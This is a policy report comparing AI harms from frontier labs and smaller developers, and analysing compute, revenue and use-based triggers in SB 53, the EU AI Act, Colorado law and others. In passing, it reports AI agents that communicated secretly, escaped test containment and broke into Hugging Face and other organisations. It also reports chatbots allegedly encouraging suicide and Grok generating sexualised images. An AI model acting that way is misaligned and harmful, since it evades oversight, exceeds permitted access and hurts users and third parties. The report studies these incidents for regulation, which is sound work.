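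Character.AI, a Californian startup, lets users talk to invented characters. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had failed to get him help. In 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle it, along with cases brought by families in three other states, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. By then Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users, had barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

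The third case involves xAI, which was well funded but trailed the leading labs. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI restricted the feature after the outcry.

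These cases only partly support the idea that lack of money leads to harm. It may explain why a hobbyist adapts an image model without testing it, but someone who makes a tool for undressing strangers neglects safety more from lack of interest than lack of money. Character.AI had trained its own models and had a licensing deal with Google reportedly worth $2.7 billion. xAI announced $20 billion of new funding during the Grok scandal and could certainly have afforded to block requests to undress people.

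### Comparing the two groups

| Case | Developer | Harm | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Frontier lab | Break-in, stolen credentials and data | One company, plus four accounts elsewhere |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Frontier lab | Break-ins | Three organisations |
| Medicare breach | Frontier lab | Break-in at a government portal | Minor direct effects |
| ChatGPT lawsuits | Frontier lab | Alleged encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions | At least eight states suing; number of victims unknown |
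| Adapted image models | Downstream developers | Sexual images made without consent | Almost 35,000 models, 15 million downloads |
| Character.AI | Startup with its own models | Alleged role in a boy's suicide | Families in four states settled |
| Grok images | Rich trailing developer | Sexualised images of women and children | About 3 million images in 11 days |

Trailing and smaller developers account for most of the known image abuse. The figures count images and model downloads rather than victims, and one person may appear in hundreds of images, while a downloaded model may never produce any. Even so, if each victim of Grok appeared in 100 images on average, Grok would have had 30,000 victims in less than two weeks. The break-ins linked to frontier labs affected only a few organisations.

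Reports of chatbot harm involve both groups. Boone reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI over allegations that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves or others. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same percentage of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users would be 30,000. Most of these people would presumably have been in distress anyway, so neither number measures harm caused by a chatbot. But a frontier lab's product can have so many users that a small failure rate affects more people than a much higher rate at a startup.

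The comparison also changes if it includes potential harm. Hugging Face recovered quickly, but a similar break-in at a hospital or a power company could have killed people. Guru told legislators about a deliberate attack, an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations and the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign and stopped it, which it couldn't have done if the group had been running a downloaded model.

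A disclosure rule could also have revealed more in some cases than in others. Before July, OpenAI had evidence that its agents were communicating secretly and reaching the internet, and outsiders had no way to know. An early report could have warned Hugging Face and led Anthropic to check its own tests sooner. A safety report would have added little about nudify websites, which advertise what they do, or about Grok, whose output anyone on X could see. Banning the conduct, as several governments have since done in some form, is a more direct remedy there. Companion chatbots are somewhere in between, because the conversations are private and only the company can count how many users are in distress.

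### Why a count of incidents is misleading

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, records an alleged developer for each incident, as well as who deployed the system and who was harmed. Using it to count incidents for frontier labs and trailing developers is difficult because its editors rely largely on news reports, which favour famous companies, and have to list the developer as unknown for many deepfake cases. Fine-tuned models add to the difficulty because the database may name the original developer, the modifier or both.

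Some incidents involve models from both trailing developers and frontier labs. Guru described attackers who break an attack into small steps, give the simpler ones to less capable open-weight models and return to a frontier model to finish. Whoever records such an attack will probably name whichever model investigators identify.

Large labs are also more likely to know about their own incidents. OpenAI reconstructed the Hugging Face breach from detailed records of its agents' actions and reasoning. Anthropic found its three cases by searching 141,000 test records, though only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. A startup may keep no such records. If one of its agents got into another company's network, the startup might never notice, and the victim might never learn whose agent it was. When Hugging Face first announced the breach, it could not tell whether the attacker was using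 a frontier lab's model or an open-weight one. It found out because OpenAI had the records and came forward.

Even a developer that notices an incident may not disclose it. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't prove that they had had none. Meta's disclosure soon afterwards supported this point.

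These gaps could greatly distort a count. Suppose five large labs have 20 incidents each and disclose half of them, while 1,000 small developers have one incident each and disclose 1%. The public would see 50 incidents from the labs and ten from the small developers, even though the small developers had ten times as many in total. But each lab had 20 times as many incidents as each small developer, so a regulator with enough staff to inspect only five companies would learn much more from the labs, even though most incidents happened elsewhere.

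Reporting bias matters much less where victims can see the harm for themselves, as they often can with fake images or a hacked database. If startups' agents were regularly carrying out attacks as large as the one on Hugging Face, some of the victims would probably have noticed, even without knowing whom to blame. Cost is another reason to expect fewer such attacks from small firms. OpenAI found that agents using extremely large amounts of computation for reasoning were the main drivers of the breach, and few startups could have paid for hundreds of them to work for days on tasks they couldn't solve.

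That protection may not last, because OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and the cost of running them is falling quickly. Anthropic's cases better show what a careless startup could already do, since they required only an open internet connection, a badly described test and basic hacking techniques. Small developers that run agents on real networks can easily make the same mistake, and they are less likely to have 141,000 records to check afterwards.

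## Rules triggered by computing power and company size

SB 53 applies to a developer based on the computing power it uses in training, and the developer's revenue determines how much it must disclose. A startup that carelessly runs AI agents on real networks therefore has no duties under the law unless it has also trained an enormous model. New York and Illinois have copied these two tests. The EU sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test. Anthropic has proposed combining the EU's threshold with a test of company size.

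### What each rule covers

According to the California Department of Technology, which must review SB 53's definitions every year, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

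Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, report serious incidents and respect the whistleblower protections. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, include their catastrophic-risk assessments in their reports and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law's fines for breaking the disclosure duties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large frontier developers, so a small company that trains a frontier model doesn't face them if it ignores its duties.

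New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Both allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. Illinois also requires independent audits. The Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature when the forum wrote its comparison in June 2026, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three laws as enacted by October.

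The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing one. These duties apply regardless of company size. Most of the information goes to the regulator, not the public.

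Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It keeps California's 10^26 threshold but exempts any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even from the lighter duties. A large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months. The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the suspension would affect the three state laws most.

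Anthropic published its own proposal the same month. It would cover only companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish a report on their overall risks every six months, certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

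| Rule | Compute threshold | Company size | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue for the full duties | Model reports and incident reports; large developers add a safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Much as in California | Similar, plus ownership filings | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
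| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26 | Much as in California | Similar to New York's, plus outside audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | 10^25 | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| Great American AI Act (US Congress) | 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue for any duties | Similar to California's, plus audits every six months | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
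| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Framework, model reports, six-monthly risk reports, outside evaluation | Proposal only |

### Four invented developers

Suppose four developers offer their models in both California and Europe, and each has produced only the model described. One of them, a rich lab, meets both of Anthropic's size tests, and the other three meet neither.

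| Developer | SB 53 | EU's 10^25 line | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich lab, model trained with 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup, model trained with 3 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Startup with $20 million revenue, model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Covered | Not covered |
| Firm that lightly fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Probably not covered | Usually not covered, under a separate rule for modifiers | Not covered |

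The rich lab may be a trailing developer or a very efficient frontier lab, and SB 53 treats both the same way. Even with thousands of employees and hundreds of millions of users, it could have no obligations under the law.

Revenue is a poor measure of a company's resources, as the startup with the largest model shows. Suppose it rents chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, runs them at 40% of that speed and pays $3 an hour for each. Training would take about 104 million chip-hours and cost roughly $310 million. Newer chips would lower the cost, but a company with $20 million in revenue would still need rich investors to cover it. A company with such investors could probably also afford a few safety staff, but it would have no duties under the federal draft because its revenue is below $50 million.

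None of the three rules clearly covers fine-tuners, the under-resourced developers many people have in mind when they worry about laggards. All three would cover a large enough original developer and leave it to that developer to make the model hard to misuse. CSIS points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that provide computing power.

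### The fine-tuning clause

The fourth developer's position under SB 53 is less certain than the others' because of how the law counts computing power. In its definition of a frontier model, the total measured against the 10^26 threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

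On a broad reading, the fine-tuner has made a frontier model, because the original training took 2 × 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning adds slightly to that total. Anyone who trained that model further, including a hobbyist with a single graphics card, would then be a frontier developer. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) also describes the total as including the original training and later fine-tuning, but that determines only which models count as frontier models.

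The narrow reading depends on the separate definition of a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If light fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, the fourth developer used 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. It would have a frontier model but would not be a frontier developer, so it would have no duties.

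The narrow reading is more convincing. The words about what the person has used would add little if someone else's training run counted as the modifier's own. The California Department of Technology must also keep the definition aimed at developers "who are themselves at the frontier", which hardly describes a hobbyist. One could reply that the developer's definition refers back to the frontier model's technical specifications, and that those include the original run. But a court would probably find it odd for the legislature to raise the revenue threshold to spare small companies and then cover thousands of hobbyists by accident.

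But the narrow reading can also exempt companies that make large modifications, not just hobbyists. Suppose one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The finished model is a frontier model because it took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. A rich company could also spend 9 × 10^25 operations making the fourth developer's 2 × 10^26 model better at cyberattacks, and the law would not cover it. The legislature could close this gap without affecting hobbyists by setting a separate, lower threshold for large modifications.

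Anthropic's proposal has a milder version of the same problem. It covers companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 operations, but it is unclear whether modifying such a model counts as developing it. This hardly matters for small firms, which the size tests would exempt anyway, but it could matter a great deal for a rich company that builds its products on open-weight models.

### Why legislators chose these triggers

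The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips it will use and for how long. No one can be sure at that stage whether the finished model will be able to help with a cyberattack. SB 53 covers a developer that has started to train a frontier model and intends to pass the compute threshold, so duties can begin before the model is finished.

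When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. It must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

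Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model meets a compute threshold. Labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator mostly has to rely on the companies' own figures. For example, the business professor Ethan Mollick learned that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, only because Anthropic contacted him after he published an article about it (Mollick's added note, quoted in Willison 2025). SB 1047's duties on computing providers might have helped, since a cloud company knows how much computing its customers buy.

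Another advantage is that few companies can afford so much computing power. The state can read a handful of safety frameworks closely, and small firms don't have to hire lawyers to find out that the law doesn't apply to them.

SB 53's original compute test could have imposed the full duties on a small but well-funded company. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee therefore added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the bill's definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. According to the California Assembly (2025), this was one of several changes that responded to the bill's opponents. Others removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and excluded models below the compute threshold.

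The same round of changes removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. California can now change the definition only by passing another law, after the technology department has made its recommendations. This protects companies from an official suddenly extending the law to them, but it also keeps the threshold the same as training methods improve, unless the legislature acts.

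### How strong models fall below the line

If Epoch AI is right that the training compute needed for a given performance falls 2.8-fold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 passed in September 2025 would need about 3.6 × 10^25 a year later and about 10^25 by the end of 2027. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering the kind of models that legislators were worried about when they set it.

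This matters less if the leaders keep using more computing power, because their newest models stay above the threshold. Many people assumed they would. Anthropic told Mollick in 2025 that its future models would be much bigger than Sonnet 3.7. On December 4, 2026, however, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models it had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 operations, and that some took much less.

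IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's argument that training compute is a worse guide to capability than people expected, because much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power. McCandlish also argues that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish still regards computing power as essential to AI research, but wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

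McCandlish clarified that the figures include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. They therefore cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. SB 53 also counts this stage, so the figures can be compared directly with California's threshold.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold, and perhaps Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 may have used 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods might cut that to a third. If so, matching Fable 5.0 would now take about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold, and another year of progress at Epoch AI's rate would lower that to about 3.6 × 10^25. These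 are one commenter's estimates, and Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model.

Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and it must publish a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. If Nesov is right that Mythos and Fable exceeded that threshold, the law covers Anthropic. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release most of its 2026 models without one, though it publishes such reports voluntarily. A less open company with equally efficient methods could keep every model below the threshold and have no duties under the law.

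McCandlish also blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. This may be only part of the reason, because the law's requirement of serious harm would probably have excluded the breach whatever the model's size.

### Distillation as a legal gap

Distillation can improve a model while adding almost nothing to its training compute. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the version with 32 billion parameters took about

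6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

Now suppose a developer trains this model on 800,000 answers from a stronger one, averaging 5,000 tokens each. That is 4 billion tokens, and the extra training takes about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations.

The addition is about 0.02% of the original total and would cost around $1,600 on the chips in the earlier example. DeepSeek used this general approach to produce its improved version of Qwen. The combined total is still about a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twentieth of California's.

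SB 53's fine-tuning clause counts work done on a "preceding foundation model" that the developer modifies. The stronger model that supplied the answers is a different model, so the computing power used to train it doesn't count towards the student model's total. The EU's law also counts the computing power used to generate artificial training data. But generating 4 billion tokens takes far less computing power than training the model that produces them, so this would barely raise the total.

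New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. Later amendments brought the law close to California's. The distillation rule applied only if the model supplying the answers was itself above 10^26, which would have been sensible when all the strongest models were. But DeepSeek's R1, which supplied the answers in the Qwen case, was far below that threshold, and most of the Claude models from 2026 now appear to be as well. A rule tied to that threshold would miss models distilled from them.

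Regulators could instead ask large developers for evidence of distillation. Anthropic proposes that covered companies monitor for unauthorised attempts to extract their models' abilities, and that governments create channels for reporting these attempts to officials and other covered developers. This would give officials some warning of which trailing developers were catching up, but officials still wouldn't know what safeguards the resulting models had. The reports would also come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping their competitors.

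### Whether to lower the line to 10^25

Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, according to IT之家, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes that its training is more efficient and that more of its models fall between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but outsiders can't check the comparison while other labs keep their figures secret.

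David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would reach too far. The costs partly support this objection. With the same chips and prices as before, a training run of that size costs about $21 million, compared with about $210 million for 10^26. A well-funded startup can afford the smaller sum. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and better chips keep making such runs cheaper.

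Anthropic answers that its proposal also has a company-size threshold, which spares startups. A startup that spends $21 million on one training run would have no duties unless it also earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. The objection is therefore much stronger against the EU's rule, which has no such exemption, than against Anthropic's proposal.

The reply works only by not covering small developers. But people who worry about startups and people who worry about trailing developers are often talking about the same companies. Z.ai, which made the hacking-capable GLM-5.3, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. If its AI revenue and research spending are still below Anthropic's limits, the proposal wouldn't cover it, however capable its models become.

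Even without the size test, a 10^25 threshold would miss some important models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, yet the model came close to GPT-5 in overall capability. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 5 × 10^24 to cover it. A training run of that size costs around $10 million on the same assumptions. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 is useful in such cases, because officials can add one strong model without adding every weak model of the same size.

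Lowering the threshold also helps only temporarily. At Epoch AI's rate, a tenfold reduction offsets about 2.2 years of better training methods. Anthropic acknowledges this in its proposal, which would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. The company also suggests that a capability-based threshold may make sense later, as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

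A capability threshold would be closer to what legislators care about, but it is harder to apply early. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and wait at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures. But the paper points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A threshold based on loss alone would therefore miss dangerous skills that a developer adds at that stage.

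These proposals concern voluntary limits for frontier labs. Loss would be even less useful for finding trailing developers, since fine-tuning an existing model to attack computer networks may not improve how well it predicts ordinary text. Tests of the finished model would detect the change, but a law that depends on the results must first require the tests, so it needs another way to decide who must run them.

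### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more thorough alternative in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, and decide which ones to cover by a feature of the company, such as its total spending on AI research. Training compute describes one model at one stage of its development. A company can also create risks through weak security, its internal use of AI and its unreleased research, even if none of its models is above a certain size.

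McCandlish's figures strengthen this argument. If a frontier lab can train leading models below 10^26, a rule based on its overall spending would still cover it, along with all its small models and internal experiments. The regulator also wouldn't need to know the size of every training run. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the list of contributors in Ziosi and colleagues' report on SB 53, but the proposal would almost certainly have covered a company that large.

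*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that led to SB 53, was more cautious about company-based rules and warned against standard measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works. A bank with high revenue may only run a chatbot, while a small lab can build a powerful model. A rule based on spending on AI research would exclude such a bank but could still miss the small lab.

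Revenue is a fairly easy measure of company size to check, especially for listed companies, but it can lag far behind an AI company's growth. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumped from $100 million to $2 billion in a year would not count as large until the next January. A lab that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing might never count. Anthropic's research-spending test would cover such a lab if it spent enough.

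Other proposals use several measures at once. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes tests for a market value above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 employees working on AI, revenue, research spending and 10^26 compute. It has a separate requirement about the capability of the company's AI systems. A longer list makes it harder for a rich company to avoid the law by staying below one number, but gives companies and regulators more tests to dispute.

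A company-based rule would cover some trailing developers but not others. It would clearly have covered Meta in early 2026, which was spending enormous sums while its models trailed the leaders', and it would also cover xAI. Covering these rich trailing developers with poor safety grades is an advantage over a rule that applies only while a model is at the frontier. But a company-based rule with a high threshold would miss almost every startup and fine-tuner, and lowering the threshold far enough to include them would defeat its main purpose.

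A combined rule could reduce these gaps by covering developers that meet either test, rather than only those that meet both. Large companies would then have duties even if their models used little computing power, and small companies would have them if they trained exceptionally large models. SB 53 already places lighter duties on small frontier developers. Extending it to large companies that use less computing power would bring in the rich lab from the table without affecting either startup or the fine-tuner.

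### What governments are reviewing

California has two reviews under way. The statutory one covers SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The technology department must send recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, shows no report filed yet. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, six months before McCandlish's statement, so those comments couldn't reflect the new figures.

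The other review came from an executive order that Newsom issued in September 2026. Its recommendations, published on November 18, go well beyond disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

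If "all AI companies" means what it appears to, this would be a bigger change for trailing developers than moving the compute threshold. A startup with a model trained using 3 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53, but would now need independent tests. Whether fine-tuners would also be covered depends on how legislators define an AI company, and they may well add exemptions, as they did for SB 53. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

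The federal government's approach is lighter. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which certain frontier developers share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its framework for these evaluations in August but decided not to publish it. A developer outside the scheme therefore can't easily tell how close it is to being included.

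The scheme reportedly exempts American open-weight models. The commercial argument for the exemption is that the United States wants its open models to compete with China's, and a review could delay them. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. A check before release is most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the government can ask a company to restrict a closed model if it discovers a problem after release.

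The exemption would also favour several trailing developers for reasons unrelated to their resources or the care they take. Nvidia, for instance, can easily afford an evaluation, and its open-weight models did badly in Gray Swan's tests of cheating. A small American lab might have a better case for being spared the cost, but under a voluntary scheme it can already decline to be evaluated.

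## Rules triggered by use or by modification

Compute and revenue thresholds leave out most under-resourced developers, but a use-based rule can reach them because it depends on what a product does. Suppose a five-person startup fine-tunes one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to rank job applicants and sells it to employers in Denver and Berlin. The startup has no duties under SB 53, but it will have duties in Colorado and the EU once their laws take effect, because both treat hiring as a sensitive use of AI. If the startup made a chatbot for lonely teenagers instead, other laws would apply.

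| Law | Trigger | Who gets the information | Relief for small firms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Use in a listed field, such as hiring, credit or policing | Authorities, business customers, people affected | Simpler documents, lower maximum fines | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A tool influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan or similar | Business customers, people affected | No size exemption, but 60 days to fix most violations | Starts in January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
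| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Running a chatbot for consumers | Users, the Attorney General | Exempts some business-focused services of any size | Starts in January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Running a chatbot that can serve as a companion | Users, the public, a state health office | None | In force since January 2026; first reports due in July 2027 |

### The EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit, insurance, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Duties for these uses were to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The EU therefore passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone systems such as the startup's now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and AI built into products such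 as toys and medical devices has until August 2, 2028.

Under the AI Act, the startup is the "provider" of its hiring tool even though Alibaba trained the model. It must prepare technical documents for the authorities, give customers instructions that explain the tool's accuracy and known risks, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool.

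The provider must also register the tool in an EU database. Some companies will argue that a tool in a listed field isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed exempting them, but the Parliament and member states refused, so they must still complete a simplified registration. This helps regulators find small developers, most of which appear on no other official list.

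Small firms can use simpler documents, and the Omnibus extended some of this relief to slightly larger companies. Fines for breaking the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A startup with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €30,000.

The rules also favour products that don't change. If the startup lawfully launches its tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A firm might therefore put off replacing an old base model with a safer one.

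The EU's AI Office will supervise most products whose maker also trained the underlying model, and national authorities will supervise the rest, including the startup's tool. Regulators in up to 27 countries will therefore be responsible for the firms with the least money for safety work.

Other use-based rules have already started. Since August 2, 2026, companies launching a chatbot in the EU have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. On December 2 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even a developer that never intended its product for that purpose breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no reasonable safeguards against them. This wording seems to fit what Grok did last winter, and the ban applies to a hobbyist's website as well as to xAI.

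### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to manage the risks of high-risk systems, assess their impact and notify the Attorney General of certain problems. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops these duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The new law mostly requires disclosure, and none of it goes routinely to the government or the public.

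The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that uses personal data and materially influences decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services. Information has to pass along the chain in two steps:

1. The developer tells each business customer what the tool is for, what kinds of data went into its training, when not to use it and how a person should review its results.
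2. The customer tells people that it uses the tool. If someone is turned down, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

In the hiring example, the startup is the developer and each employer in Denver is a customer. Alibaba would probably have no duties, because the law excludes an earlier developer if an unrelated company modifies its technology in a way that changes the intended use. This exclusion applies however little computing the startup used.

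If a larger software company builds the startup's ranking tool into its own product, the Attorney General's draft rules would make the larger company a "midstream developer". That company would have to get the startup's documents and pass them on, according to Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell. This could help fine-tuners get better information from their suppliers, but only from suppliers whose products the law covers. A company that releases a general-purpose model and forbids its use in such decisions could stay outside the law.

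The duties are also easier for a startup that has never tested its tool. A developer must describe "known" limitations and risks, and such a startup may know of almost none. The 2024 law's risk assessments would have made that ignorance harder to defend.

The 2024 law exempted smaller deployers, according to New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation*. The new law has no size exemption but requires less of everyone. Size matters only for human review, which companies must offer when it is commercially reasonable. The draft rules would take a company's size and capacity into account in judging that.

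California's new regulations on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law, but apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The privacy law has size tests, such as annual revenue above roughly $26 million or personal data on 100,000 people. The five-person startup could easily fall below them, so a use-based rule reaches small developers only if it has no size threshold.

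Nobody can yet say how well Colorado's law works. After xAI sued over the 2024 version, a federal court barred the Attorney General from enforcing that version or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement. The suspension still applied in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The Attorney General has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*) objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear.

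Only the Attorney General can enforce the disclosure duties. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 800 hours of work. If the law covered 1,000 developers and employers, that would allow 48 minutes for each. Existing staff can help, but a small developer that ignores the law probably faces little risk of enforcement unless someone complains.

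### Companion chatbots

California passed SB 243 in October 2025, after reports of teenagers harmed by conversations with chatbots. As passed, it covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and most characters in video games. It applies regardless of the operator's size or the model's training compute.

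An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and publish the details. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to crisis services.

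The yearly count of referrals is a good example of useful disclosure by a company that may be neither large nor near the frontier, but it could mislead. An operator that fails to notice most suicidal users will report fewer referrals than a careful competitor with the same number of users.

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, may be better on this point. It also requires annual reports, and the Colorado Attorney General's office can ask for any further figures it needs to judge whether the safeguards work, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. For instance, it could ask what share of a standard set of test conversations the operator's system identified as dangerous.

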